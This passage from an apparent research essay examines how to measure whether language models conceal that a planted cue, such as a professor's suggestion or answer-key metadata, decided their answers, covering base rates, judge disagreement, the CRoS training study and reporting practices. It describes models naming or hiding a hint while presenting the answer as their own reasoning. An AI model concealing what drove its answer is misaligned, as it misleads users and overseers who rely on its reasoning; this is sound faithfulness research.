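| Several sufficient causes | Unknown | Correct cues |
| Effects exaggerated by selection | Overstates it | Weak cues tested with few runs |
| A judge that accepts any mention as disclosure | Understates it | Opinions and earlier answers |
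| A judge that misses a disclosure | Overstates it | Long reasoning |

The first two errors can come from the same run. Suppose a model mentions the professor, works through the question and arrives at B by chance. A judge that accepts any mention counts this switch as a disclosure, which lowers the omission rate, but a stricter judge that requires the answer to depend on the professor counts it as an omission, which raises the rate.

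A model is most likely to switch to the cued answer by chance when that answer is correct, because a model that first answers wrongly often gets it right on a second attempt. It is also more likely to have a good argument of its own for a correct option, so the cue may be one of several sufficient causes.

Hard questions raise the base rate even when the cue is wrong. OLMo-3-7B answered 79.5% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 49.2% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, which puts its average base rate at 6.8% on MMLU and 16.9% on GPQA-Diamond. However, models also follow wrong cues more often on hard questions, as Redwood Research found for almost all of the thirty models in its August 2026 replication. The higher cued rate offsets some of the higher base rate, so hard questions don't always give wider bounds.

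### Mentioning a cue and depending on it

The sensitivity analysis takes the judge's verdicts as given, but they are uncertain too. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A search for 38 keyword patterns, such as "professor suggests", found disclosure in 74.4% of them. A two-stage pipeline, which ran the same search and then had three language models decide the unmatched texts by majority vote, found it in 82.6%. Sonnet, judging whether the cue was a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%.

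The keyword figure needs some caution because Young's rates for each cue imply 81.9% overall, while the rates for each model imply 74.4%. At least one set must contain an error. The totals for the pipeline and for Sonnet are consistent.

The models' rankings also changed with the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. For Qwen3.5-27B, the scoring method matters much more than chance, because its omission rate is 1% with the pipeline and 32% with Sonnet, while chance accounts for a range of at most ten points. The method matters less than chance for Seed, whose two rates differ by less than three points.

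Most of the disagreement concerns responses that mention the cue but don't give it as the reason for the answer. In Young's example, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as disclosure, but Sonnet doesn't, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Among the 2,034 switches with the professor cue, the pipeline found disclosure and Sonnet didn't in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in two.

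Young considers both readings defensible, and they are if judged on the text alone, but the answer rates support Sonnet's here. If chance produced about 186 of the professor switches, as reordering suggests, then the professor's opinion decided at least about 700 of the 883. In those runs, the model named the professor but wrongly presented the answer as its own conclusion, so a reader would learn that the opinion was in the prompt but not that the answer depended on it.

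Sonnet's stricter reading is less reliable on other cues. For the metadata cue, it counted the remark that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format" as an implicit reference to the answer key. It also received at most 8,000 characters of each chain of thought, with the middle cut out of longer ones. OLMo-3-7B's median chain is 3,818 tokens, or roughly 15,000 characters, so Sonnet received about half of a typical one. It may have classified some chains as omissions because the cut removed the passage that disclosed the cue.

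The omission rate also depends on which part of the output is searched. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final response separately for words related to the cue. In 55.4% of about 10,500 switches, such words appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both places in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. The omission rate is therefore 67% if only the final responses are searched and 12% if only the reasoning is. The difference is clearest for GPT-OSS-120B, which used such words in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 final responses.

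The 12% is probably too low. The search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in reasoning that has nothing to do with a cue. Running the same search on uncued runs would show how often that happens.

### Why a better judge is not enough

Even if a perfect judge confirmed all of Sonnet's verdicts on Seed, a base rate of 9.4% on every question would still leave Seed's omission rate among the answers the cue decided anywhere between 39% and 92%. The range is wide because the judge can establish what the text discloses but not which answers the cue decided.

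A judge could narrow the range only by recognising from the text which answers changed by chance. Young's instructions make this difficult because they tell the judge that the model changed its answer to match the hint, which assumes that the hint caused the change. If an answer changed by chance and the judge correctly finds no reliance on the hint in the text, that answer is still counted as an omission.

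Without that information, judges find it hard to tell real reasoning from a justification written afterwards. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 1,303 explanations that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and asked it to score how unfaithful each one was. It scored an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one 83% of the time when the answers were correct and 68% when they were wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Studies like Young's work mostly with explanations of wrong answers, which are harder to judge, because every switch to a wrong cue ends in a wrong answer.

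A stronger judge might do better. But the human labels also come from reading the text, so agreement with them would not show that a judge can detect what decided an answer. In the same study, for example, Llama answered E to a maths problem and then, with a hint, produced a coherent derivation of B. Nothing in the text distinguishes this derivation from a successful second attempt.

### Designs with a base rate near zero

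The bounds close when the base rate is zero. Researchers can get close to this in several ways, each at some cost in realism.

The simplest method is to use wrong cues on questions that the model reliably gets right, which a single correct answer can't establish. If the cued answer never appears in n uncued runs, the base rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 30 runs only put it below 10%. With a cued rate of 50%, the two bounds are within ten points of each other once the base rate is under 4.5%, which takes about 65 such runs on a single question. An average over many questions needs far fewer runs per question.

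This design tests models on questions they can already answer without help. Changing such an answer takes a strong cue or a very deferential model. People more often rely on models for questions they can't check themselves, where a correct or half-plausible suggestion may be enough to change the model's answer.

*CRoS* (October 2026) combines wrong cues and correctly answered questions with open-ended answers. The paper tests a training reward that is higher when shuffling the steps of a model's reasoning makes its answer less likely. To test whether this training makes models disclose hints more often, the researchers gave Gemma-3-4B four kinds of hint on 27 sets of puzzles and problems. The trained model disclosed the hint in 34.0% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 20.2% before training. Under a stricter count, which required the text to name the source of the hint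 or the answer provided, the rates were 26.0% and 12.1%. The stricter count lowered both rates by about 8 percentage points, but the gain from training was about 14 points under either count.

In one problem, the model has to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The correct answer is 0.234375, but the metadata gives 0.24609375, a number the model is very unlikely to produce by accident. One of the comparison models set up the right multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but wrote the metadata's number as the result without mentioning its source. This is about as strong as evidence of concealment from a single pair of runs can be.

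Open-ended questions don't always work this well. In another problem from the paper, the model has to count a woman's female colleagues. The right answer is 6 and the hinted answer is 7, which a model could also reach by miscounting. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, solved only 37% of the puzzles in the five unseen sets used to test accuracy, so some of its correct uncued answers may have been lucky.

Chance switches also affect the comparison between the model before and after training, because training changed how often it followed hints. Its sycophancy score, averaged over four kinds of hint, rose from 0.106 to 0.218. If that score is the share of answers that moved to the hint, the same number of chance switches would make up a larger part of the total before training. Suppose that on 2% of questions the answer moves to the hint by chance and the model doesn't mention the hint. Removing those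 cases would raise the disclosure rate from 20.2% to 25% before training and from 34.0% to 37% after it, so most of the gain would remain.

A third design uses problems that the model can't solve without a clue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took this approach in August 2025. According to Young's summary, METR argued that reasoning can be informative even where it is unfaithful. Unlike the other two designs, this one keeps the base rate, meaning how often the model would give the clue's answer without seeing the clue, close to zero even when the clue is correct. But the model's answer then depends almost entirely on the clue, and if the model also has to decode the clue in writing, it can hardly avoid revealing it. A high disclosure rate on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would mention a professor's opinion that slightly tilted a close decision.

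Researchers can also build examples in which they know the cause in advance, but these may not resemble the unfaithful reasoning that models produce on their own. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, then trained classifiers on the models' internal states to recognise these justifications. The classifiers didn't work on explanations that people had labelled as unfaithful. Classifiers trained on answer switches caused by hints did, though only for some models and sources of data. Examples with known causes have still been useful for testing other measures. According to the same paper, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) found that measures based on disturbing a model's reasoning did worse than chance against labels based on known causes.

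### What a study should report

Most of these problems are cheap to reduce if researchers plan for them. A study that claims a model conceals what decided its answers should do the following, in this order:

1. **Repeat the runs with and without the cue.** Report the base rate and the cued rate for each question. Thirty runs of each are enough for a rough estimate. Where that costs too much, even one extra uncued run per question gives the overall rate of chance switches.
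2. **Add a placebo cue.** Report its switch rate next to that of every real cue, for each model separately. For a cue that reorders the options, the placebo is a random reordering.
3. **Select questions on one set of runs and measure on another.** Report how many questions pass and how many of them the models have in common.
4. **Give bounds for each question.** Publish the individual ranges as well as their average.
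5. **Judge the uncued runs and the unchanged answers too.** Disclosures that the judge reports in uncued runs are false alarms, and those in unchanged answers help to show whether a model credits the cue out of habit. Young judged only the switches, so his data can't show either. Researchers should also publish the judge's instructions, count mention and dependence separately, and state whether the rate covers the reasoning, the final response or both.
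6. **Separate correct cues from incorrect ones.** A low disclosure rate for correct cues is good evidence of concealment only on questions that the model keeps getting wrong in fresh uncued runs.
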